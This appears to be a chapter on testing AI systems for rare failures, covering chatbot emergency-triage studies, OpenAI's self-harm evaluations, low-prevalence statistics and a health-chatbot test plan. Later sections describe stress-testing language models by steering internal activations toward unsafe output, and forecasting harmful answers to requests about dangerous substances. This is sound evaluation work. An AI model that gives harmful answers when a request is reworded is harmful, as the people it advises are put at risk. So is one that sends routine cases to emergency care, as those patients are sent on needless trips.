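*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these instructions mattered. It gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, in four formats. The first was the original prompt, word for word. The second reworded the case as a patient might put it, keeping every fact, and let the model answer in its own words. The third used the patient's wording but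 demanded a single letter. The fourth kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer.

The format made little difference to average accuracy over all 60 vignettes, which ranged from 79% to 84%, but it made a large difference in the four emergencies. The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department immediately. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

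| Emergency | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In the fourth format, with the original wording and a free answer, the rate was 35%.

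Free text scored worse mainly because the scale has no level for "today". For DKA without measurements, the typical answer was that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up in DKA) at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take any. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. They scored "be seen today" as "within 24 to 48 hours" because it was less urgent than "go to the emergency department now". That counts as a miss, and every free-text miss was of this kind.

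A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated the two from these cases as appropriate and safe. About 60% of all the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked a question. In real use, the patient could reply and the chatbot could then change its advice, but the test scored its first answer as final.

The 50% can't be dismissed as a scoring error, however. When the models had to choose a letter, all 12 answers about DKA without measurements sent the patient to the emergency department. In free text, most answers advised getting care less urgently or only under certain conditions. Real patients read the free text, and one told to get care "today" may finish the working day first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored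 it, because the models generated a new answer for each format.

Free-text answers can also look better than multiple-choice ones. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario, the same researchers found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 and 25 answers, respectively, while two Claude models from Anthropic got all 25 right in both formats. The first version of the paper concluded from such results that the test format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The current version withdraws that claim and adds "not only" to the title.

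### What the replication leaves standing

The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, which is not available in Australia, where the researchers work, so its 17% miss rate is for other models. The researchers suggest comparing that rate with ChatGPT Health's one miss in four on the same four basic vignettes, instead of with the 52% from all 64 answers.

That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. For asthma without measurements, it gave the wrong level in 15 of the 16 variants and got only the basic version right. Four answers are also far too few for a comparison. The replication may also understate the effect of the variations. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies to two models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16 of 32 answers, an under-triage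 rate of 50%, and it did worse when relatives had played the symptoms down.

The asthma case with measurements is the clearest evidence of a weakness in ChatGPT Health itself. The published counts imply that it missed this emergency in 13 of 16 answers. With the same prompt and the same basic facts, the six other models caught it in all 12 answers. The format can't explain that difference, although the version of the model might, since ChatGPT Health was tested in its first week. OpenEvidence, another medical chatbot, also did much better on the same set of emergencies, with an under-triage rate of 12.5% overall and zero when the vignette included measurements.

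The doctor who reviewed the replication's answers also thought the asthma patients didn't need an emergency department, since they could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's misses would fall from 33 to 5, or 8% of the 64 answers. But one doctor's opinion shouldn't outweigh that of three who worked from guidelines and agreed closely. The objection is also weaker for the version with measurements, because people having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests they are tiring. The answer key may well be too strict for the version without measurements, where almost every model gave the "wrong" answer in every format.

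### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test, on different emergencies, found far fewer misses. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 psychiatric vignettes in 28 sets of four, with each set containing one vignette for each level of urgency. The cases included depression, psychosis, eating disorders, drug use and confusion. A language model wrote the vignettes, and a psychiatrist checked every one. Another model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or a relative, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Each chatbot then chose a level of urgency for each message.

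The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%. Each time, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers counted only the cases that at least three-quarters of a separate group of clinicians had rated as emergencies.

The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 misses, but they also did so in 96% of all their answers, so the rating carries almost no information. Ramaswamy and his colleagues had found a similar result with numerical scores. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even that small gap disappeared when they compared different answers to the same vignette. A patient, or a program that passes doubtful cases to a human, therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to reveal a missed emergency.

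Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated a case as more urgent than it was, including more than half of all answers to routine cases. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a similar order but drew the lines between urgency levels in different places, as one would expect if companies had weighed missed emergencies against false alarms differently. The researchers speculate that recent safety training, or the many accounts of worsening illness in the training data, made the chatbots so cautious, but they tested neither idea.

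The chatbots were least accurate in the middle of the scale, where ChatGPT Health had been most accurate. They correctly judged only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The two tests used different illnesses and instructions, but the contrast makes it unlikely that a shortage of extreme cases in training data affects every chatbot in the same way.

The answer format mattered much less here. In a second run, the prompt left out psychiatric triage and the four levels and asked only for one sentence about what to do next and when. The chatbots caught 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% in the main test. The scores may have changed so little because one sentence leaves little room for conditional advice.

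Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. The bigger limitation is that every message was complete. A real person in a crisis may mention the most important fact late, in passing, or not at all, so the results are probably better than the same chatbots would get in ordinary use.

### More than a million people a week

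OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate amounts to at least 1.2 million people a week.

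The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, that finding most of them means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can change the figure considerably. It also doesn't say how many of these people were in immediate danger. If one in 100 was, a chatbot that missed 5.5% of those 12,000 people would fail 660 of them every week, even though they would be fewer than one in a million of its users. The 5.5% comes from constructed cases, and the rate in real conversations could be higher or lower, but even a rate ten times lower would mean more than 3,000 people a year.

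False alarms can also affect many people. If a chatbot wrongly urged 1% of 800 million users to seek emergency care, that would be 8 million people. A company can't make its chatbot safe simply by having it recommend the emergency department more often.

### How OpenAI tests these conversations

Because dangerous conversations are so rare, OpenAI tests its models on difficult cases as well as measuring ordinary use. In October 2025 it reported a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because its models were likely to answer them badly. An automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's policy in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across mental-health topics,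 so the scores depend partly on who is judging.

Danger may become clear only over many messages or several separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. It reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

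The newest tests come closer to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released that September, describes tests in which a program plays a distressed user and reacts to each of the model's replies, so the conversation is not scripted in advance. OpenAI checks every reply, not just the last, and says that Astra did better than its predecessor on self-harm, other mental-health problems and emotional dependence. In other tests, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation.

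These tests address a weakness of the triage studies, which all stopped after one answer. But they measure the share of replies that comply with policy, which can look better than a user's experience. If 99% of replies are safe and errors occur at random, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI also cautions that it built the tests around cases its models had handled badly, so the error rates do not apply to typical conversations. The scores can show which model is better, but not how many people in danger get a bad answer.

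It is also unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the erratic crisis banner. The company runs some of its main safety tests on the model alone, without the product's other safeguards. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the model, but these tests would not detect a fault in the banner. Someone outside the company could repeat the banner test fairly easily, since the original needed only 14 vignettes.

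### Emergencies without the usual signs

Current chatbots from several companies recognise most physical and psychiatric emergencies when a message describes them fully and in a familiar form. In the remaining misses, the chatbots treated the absence of one well-known sign as reassuring, even though other facts in the message were enough to make the case an emergency. ChatGPT Health played down the asthma attack because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots often recognised that someone was rapidly getting worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but chose a less urgent level of care because the person was not actively suicidal or violent.

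How often this happens is much less certain. The rate of under-triage changes with the model, the illness, the answer key and whether the chatbot has to reply with a letter or in prose, so no single figure describes all chatbots. Ramaswamy and his colleagues argued that their 52% was probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete information than a vignette. But real patients can answer questions, and the study's prompt did not allow the chatbot to ask any. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest settling the matter by testing chatbots in conversations where the patient's answers are written in advance, so that the chatbot can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work.

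## How to test for rare failures

Tests of how chatbots judge emergencies disagree partly because they contain so few emergencies. The 52% miss rate for ChatGPT Health came from only four vignettes. Even a large random sample of real messages would be nearly all routine, so the usual overall scores would hardly change if a system missed the few emergencies in it.

### Accuracy when emergencies are rare

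Suppose a health service receives 100,000 messages from patients, and 100 of them describe emergencies. A program that catches 90 of the emergencies and raises 999 false alarms is wrong 1,009 times, so its accuracy is 98.99%. A program that never raises an alarm is wrong only 100 times, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. The program that gives warnings avoids 90 misses but raises 999 false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

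Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that a system that looks for something rare can have high accuracy and still be of little use. One of their examples from drug safety is a program that removes people's names from reports of suspected side effects so that agencies can share the reports. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, tested such a program on 5,042 UK reports. Of the 263,451 words, initials and numbers in the reports, only 179 belonged to names. The program caught 155 of these and wrongly removed 127 other items. Its accuracy was 99.94%, but a program that removed nothing would have scored 99.93%.

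Recall and precision are more informative here. The program's recall was 87%, the share of name parts that it caught, and its precision was 55%, the share of its removals that were correct. However, precision depends heavily on how common the rare thing is in the test:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of cases that are dangerous, r is the recall and f is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm. The program that caught 90 of 100 emergencies has r = 90% and f = 1%. If emergencies make up half of a test set, its precision is 99%. At one emergency per 1,000 messages, its precision is 8%.

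The name-removing program scored far better on a collection of US hospital records full of names, with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 97.2%. If its error rates had stayed the same on the UK reports, the scarcity of names alone would have cut its precision to about 78%. The rest of the drop came from extra errors on a different kind of text. Norén and colleagues list an unrealistic share of rare events and a lack of difficult examples among the main pitfalls in such tests.

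*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The organisers used a test set with a realistic share of these changes and required very high recall. No team's precision reached 4%, so every system raised at least 24 false alarms for each correct one. Several teams had still done well on scores that only measure how a system ranks cases. A doctor who has checked 24 false alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next one, even though a 4% chance of cancer is above the 3% risk at which NICE wants doctors to refer patients.

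Recall has its own blind spot, because it counts every miss equally. Of the 100 emergencies, let 80 be broken bones and 20 be life-threatening infections. A program that misses ten broken bones has the same 90% recall as one that misses ten infections. A better score weights each kind of case by the harm of missing it:

harm per message = Σₖ (πₖ × mₖ × Cₖ) + (share of messages that are false alarms) × (cost of a false alarm)

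where πₖ is the share of messages that belong to dangerous kind k, mₖ is the system's miss rate for that kind and Cₖ is the harm of one miss. If missing an infection is 100 times as bad as missing a broken bone, the second program's misses do 100 times as much harm.

Someone also has to examine the individual misses. In the UK reports, the name-removing program left at least part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one. A drug-safety expert judged that one of these leaks could identify a person directly, two could do so indirectly, and the other ten were harmless. Norén and colleagues recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics.

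### Kinds of case that nobody has named

Testers can score each kind of case separately only if someone has named the kinds. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system can do badly on an unnamed kind with little effect on its overall score. For example, the single label "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks.

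A troubling example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can kill a patient who goes untreated. It is usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The network's overall AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall score. The network had presumably learned to look for the tube, another case of past care making the data misleading.

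The radiologist found this kind of case by reviewing errors. That method works well if the errors share something a person can see, but less well for a very rare kind of case, because the test set may contain only one or two examples of it.

Experts can instead list the kinds of cases in advance and label each test case by kind. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detects hip fractures, they found that it caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The list protects patients only against failures the experts thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make it out of date.

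An easier method is to have a program group the test cases by the features the network extracts from them, and then compare the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the patients in the group with more errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with fewer. Someone looking at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. But on a set of bone X-rays, the groups had nearly the same proportions of the kinds of case the researchers already knew about.

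Hospitals often divide a system's results by whatever the records contain, such as age or sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients don't always match these divisions. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image that nobody records. Grouping images automatically by their learned features can miss those failures too, because training teaches a network to ignore details that are irrelevant to the label, so images that share a troublesome detail may not have similar features.

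### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability p and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 95% confidence bound of 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence level, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 trials in total. Even at a rate of one failure in 10,000 uses, a system used a million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

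The trials also have to include the dangerous situation. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, 30,000 random messages contain about 30 emergencies. A system that catches all 30 might still miss up to 10% of emergencies. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) had only 3 to 21 positive cases of some findings, and warns that chance dominates the scores for these. A system that detects all of three cases has 100% recall, but an exact calculation can't rule out a miss rate of 63%.

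The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In the US, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that humans drive, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* takes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the company would have to drive them about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, before the difference clearly exceeded chance. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the comparison, and concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release.

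Waymo's fleet was covering 2 million miles a week by autumn 2025, and at that rate it would take about two and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Driving that far is now possible, but the fleet does it with passengers on board, so it can't serve as a test before release.

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rate with far less driving. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant took the RAND figures to require about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars must drive in the same range of conditions, and as often, as the human drivers they are compared with. A million miles in dry weather would reveal little about floods. Strictly, the cars must also keep the same software throughout.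 Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a new release, so the trouble-free miles before it were poor evidence of how the cars would drive afterward.

Testers can collect known examples instead of waiting for rare events, but those examples may be unrepresentative. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, built a program to find duplicate reports of side effects, which can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. Their data included about 27 million drug reports, or more than 300 trillion possible pairs. Even a random sample of 100 million pairs would probably contain at most a few duplicates. The researchers therefore tested the program on five collections of known duplicates, most of them from national agencies. For drugs, the share of known duplicates it found ranged from 40% to 86% across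 the collections.

A test on only the most favourable collection would have given 86%. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because the collections contain only duplicates that people or earlier programs had already found, and probably lack those that are hard to notice. A hospital's file of known missed emergencies probably has the same gap.

### Changing one fact at a time

When real examples are scarce, testers can write their own. The most informative ones come in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, a doctor could write a realistic message from an adult with a mild fever, then a second version that adds only that the patient is having chemotherapy. The system's advice should change from resting at home to going to hospital. The doctor could also add a fact to the original message that should make no difference, such as a normal result from an irrelevant test. If the advice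 stays the same in the chemotherapy version or changes in the irrelevant one, the testers know which fact the system mishandled.

Meldau and colleagues used this method to investigate the only full name that their program had failed to remove. The name was of Indian origin, which raised the worry that the program handled such names badly. They replaced it in the report with other names, including a common Indian name, two mixtures of the real and common names, and the names of all four researchers. The program caught all of these, though it caught only half of "John Smith". It also caught the missed name when the researchers put it into a different report. The failure therefore seems to have come from the combination of that name and that context, so retraining the program on more Indian names might not have fixed it. The researchers acknowledge that so few substitutions can't rule out a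 general weakness with Indian names.

The method assumes that the altered case could really occur and that the testers know the right answer. Changing a single fact can produce a case that could not occur, as it did with Pias and colleagues' patients who had only one critical sign. A system may also do better on constructed cases than on real ones if the doctor who wrote them described the danger more clearly than a patient would. Testers can reduce both problems by starting from real cases and asking doctors who have not seen the system's answers whether each altered case is plausible and what the right advice is. They should also include plenty of safe cases, since a test made up only of emergencies favours a system that always raises the alarm, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

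### Searching for failures in simulation

Writing test cases by hand is slow, and people mostly write the ones they can imagine. A program can instead search for failures in a simulator. Engineers describe a scene with a few adjustable quantities, such as the car's speed, when a pedestrian steps out, her direction, the light and the wetness of the road. They also choose a score for how close a run came to disaster, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The program runs random scenes, keeps those with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and runs them again, repeating this until it finds collisions. Five quantities with 20 settings each give 3.2 million combinations, but a search guided by near misses may need only a few thousand runs.

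Hakim and Agrawal used a search like this to produce a more destructive version of Hurricane Fiona. The result is a useful warning that such a storm may be physically possible. But because the search is designed to find the worst result it can, finding a disaster does not show how likely it is.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if they vary the wrong things or stop too soon. An unrealistic simulator makes both problems worse. When Volvo simulated variations of Elaine Herzberg's path across the road in Tempe, it assumed perfect sensors. That was reasonable for estimating what its braking system could have done. But if Uber had tested its software in a simulator that always supplied the correct label, no amount of searching would have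 revealed the software's repeated changes of label.

Engineers should treat a failure in simulation as a lead to check, either by trying to reproduce it on a test track or by looking for similar scenes in real driving records. A simulation search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because it covers only the quantities that someone chose to vary.

### Importance sampling

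*Importance sampling* can turn simulated failures into an estimate of how often they will happen. The testers make the dangerous situation far more common than it really is, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of case x, q(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

failure rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

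The testers draw k cases from q and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose one drive in 10,000 meets a flood. Engineers simulate 1,000 drives and put a flood in half of them. They then give each flooded drive a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the car drives into deep water in 100 drives, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 drives. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would need to simulate 50,000 drives to see one such failure on average.

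The estimate is accurate only if p, the share of drives that meet a flood, is accurate. If p is set at one in 10,000 but the real share is one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The test must also be able to produce every kind of failure often enough to measure it. If the simulator has no ice, the estimate leaves out failures on ice, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

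*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to chatbots. A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. To make harmful answers more common, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model. They recorded the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to the activity as the model generated text. They blended the unsafe version with the original model to keep the blend similar to the original, sampled answers from the blend, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

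The tests covered five fairly small models, with up to roughly 14 billion parameters, and used 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. The method's estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. It generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all the requests that the models sometimes answered harmfully. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 ordinary samples per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

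These counts depend on the program that judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model that answered each request 10,000 times would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The program can't have been that inaccurate on Olmo's answers, because it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests. But it could be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, so somebody should read a sample of the answers it flags.

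Testers also need access to a model's internal activity and to the probability of each word it writes. The company that makes a chatbot has this access, but outsiders often don't.

### Forecasting from a small test

Importance sampling estimates the risk from one request, but a company needs to know the risk from millions of requests that people have not yet made. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast this risk from a few hundred test requests. They noticed that two requests can both produce only safe answers in a test even if one has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and the other might have a one-in-a-hundred chance. The larger the set of requests, the riskier its riskiest request tends to be.

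The method first estimates p, the chance of a harmful answer, for each test request, and converts it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast of the riskiest request among that many. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists extrapolate from past floods to a once-in-a-century flood in a similar way.

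The table gives an invented example. For simplicity, two measured values fix the line.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

The chances in the first two rows are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. A tester who saw no harmful answers to the first 1,000 requests would still have reason to expect some as the number of requests grows.

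In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been much less accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That is probably the most useful result for safety, because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

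Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. The models are now old, and the longest forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody can check that before release.

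The forecasts also assume that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They still predicted the average and worst risks from requests the models hadn't yet seen well, using more accurate estimates for individual requests. This supports using the forecasts for new requests similar to the tested ones, but not when users change what they ask for, as people trying to misuse a model will.

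### A test plan for a health chatbot

To see how these methods fit together, imagine that a health service plans to use a chatbot at night and at weekends. People describe their symptoms, and the chatbot sends them to the emergency department, passes them to a nurse, or tells them to wait for their own doctor. The service expects a million messages a year, 1,000 of them about emergencies. All the figures in this plan are invented.

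Before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, doctors and nurses list the cases it must not miss. If they see results first, they may be tempted to leave out cases it handles badly. The list should include emergencies that look mild at first, such as an asthma attack in someone who can still speak in full sentences or a fever during chemotherapy. Records of past complaints and missed diagnoses will suggest others. In this example, the doctors and nurses agree on 20 kinds of emergency and write 60 different cases of each, pairing every case with a similar one that is not an emergency.

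The service then decides how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one miss, and sets a pass mark. If it chooses 200 trips, the chatbot should send people to hospital at any risk above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and 10,000 needless trips a year are worth accepting only if they prevent at least 50 misses. The pass mark might be no misses in the 60 cases of each kind, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. This is a weak guarantee, because a chatbot that missed 5% of every kind would still pass on about one of the 20 kinds by luck. Reducing the bound to 1% would take 300 cases of each kind, which the service may want for the deadliest kinds.

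The testers present each case in several forms, because answers to the same triage cases have varied with the format. One version might be in the patient's hurried words and another from a relative who plays down the problem. The crucial fact might come at the end, or only when the chatbot asks for it. The testers should let the chatbot reply as it would in real use, and score the whole conversation. The versions test how robust the chatbot is, but 60 cases in five versions each still count as 60 cases in calculating the bound, not 300. The testers should also repeat each version, because if the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular message 1% of the time, ten tries have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

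The nurses are part of the system, so the service has to test the fallback too. Suppose that, out of 100 emergencies, the chatbot sends 85 to hospital, passes 10 to a nurse and wrongly reassures 5. If the nurses miss one in ten, the system misses 6 in total. The service can measure how often the nurses miss emergencies by planting test cases among their ordinary messages, with their agreement. It should also check how long the queue gets on a busy Sunday night, and what patients see if nobody is available. In Austin, the robotaxi that passed a school bus had sent a person the right question and received the wrong answer. Testing the software alone would not have revealed that error.

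The report on the test should give the uncertainty for each kind of case. Part of it might look like this.

| Kind of emergency | Cases | Misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Fever during chemotherapy | 60 | 1 | 8% |
| Asthma, still speaking in sentences | 60 | 6 | 19% |

This chatbot fails on the last two. An average over all 20 kinds might have looked excellent, since seven misses in 1,200 cases is a miss rate of only 0.6%. That average is also hard to interpret because the list contains equal numbers of each kind, although some are more common than others in real life. The report should explain this limitation, identify the cases the testers constructed, and describe how they checked that these were realistic.

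If the chatbot passes after repairs, the service should release it gradually and keep looking for misses, because many patients who receive bad advice will never report it. The service could check which people went into hospital within two days of being told to wait, and have doctors read a random sample of the other conversations. It should add each confirmed miss to the test list, along with variations on it. The testers also need to keep some cases secret from the engineers, because a case used to repair the chatbot no longer shows how well it handles new ones. They must rerun the whole test after every update.

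Drug regulators already do something like this. Trials before approval are too small to reveal very rare side effects and often exclude vulnerable patients, as Barrett and colleagues note, so agencies keep collecting reports for as long as a drug is in use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for similar monitoring of medical AI, with the option to recall or withdraw a product. This monitoring would have the same weakness as the drug system, where reporting is largely voluntary. A small number of reports may mean either that a product is safe or that few people report problems.

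### What standards and the law require

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers several of these steps. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a sensor misreading an unusual scene. Manufacturers that follow it must identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, set criteria for acceptable risk, test known scenarios and look for unknown ones, and monitor the vehicles in use. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it, and it doesn't apply to chatbots.

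The European Union's AI Act classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, a category that would probably include this chatbot. Once the Act's requirements for these systems take effect, developers will have to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, allow for human oversight, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Neither the Act nor the standard specifically requires developers to vary the wording of test cases or publish the uncertainty for each kind of emergency, and both largely leave developers to decide how many misses are too many.
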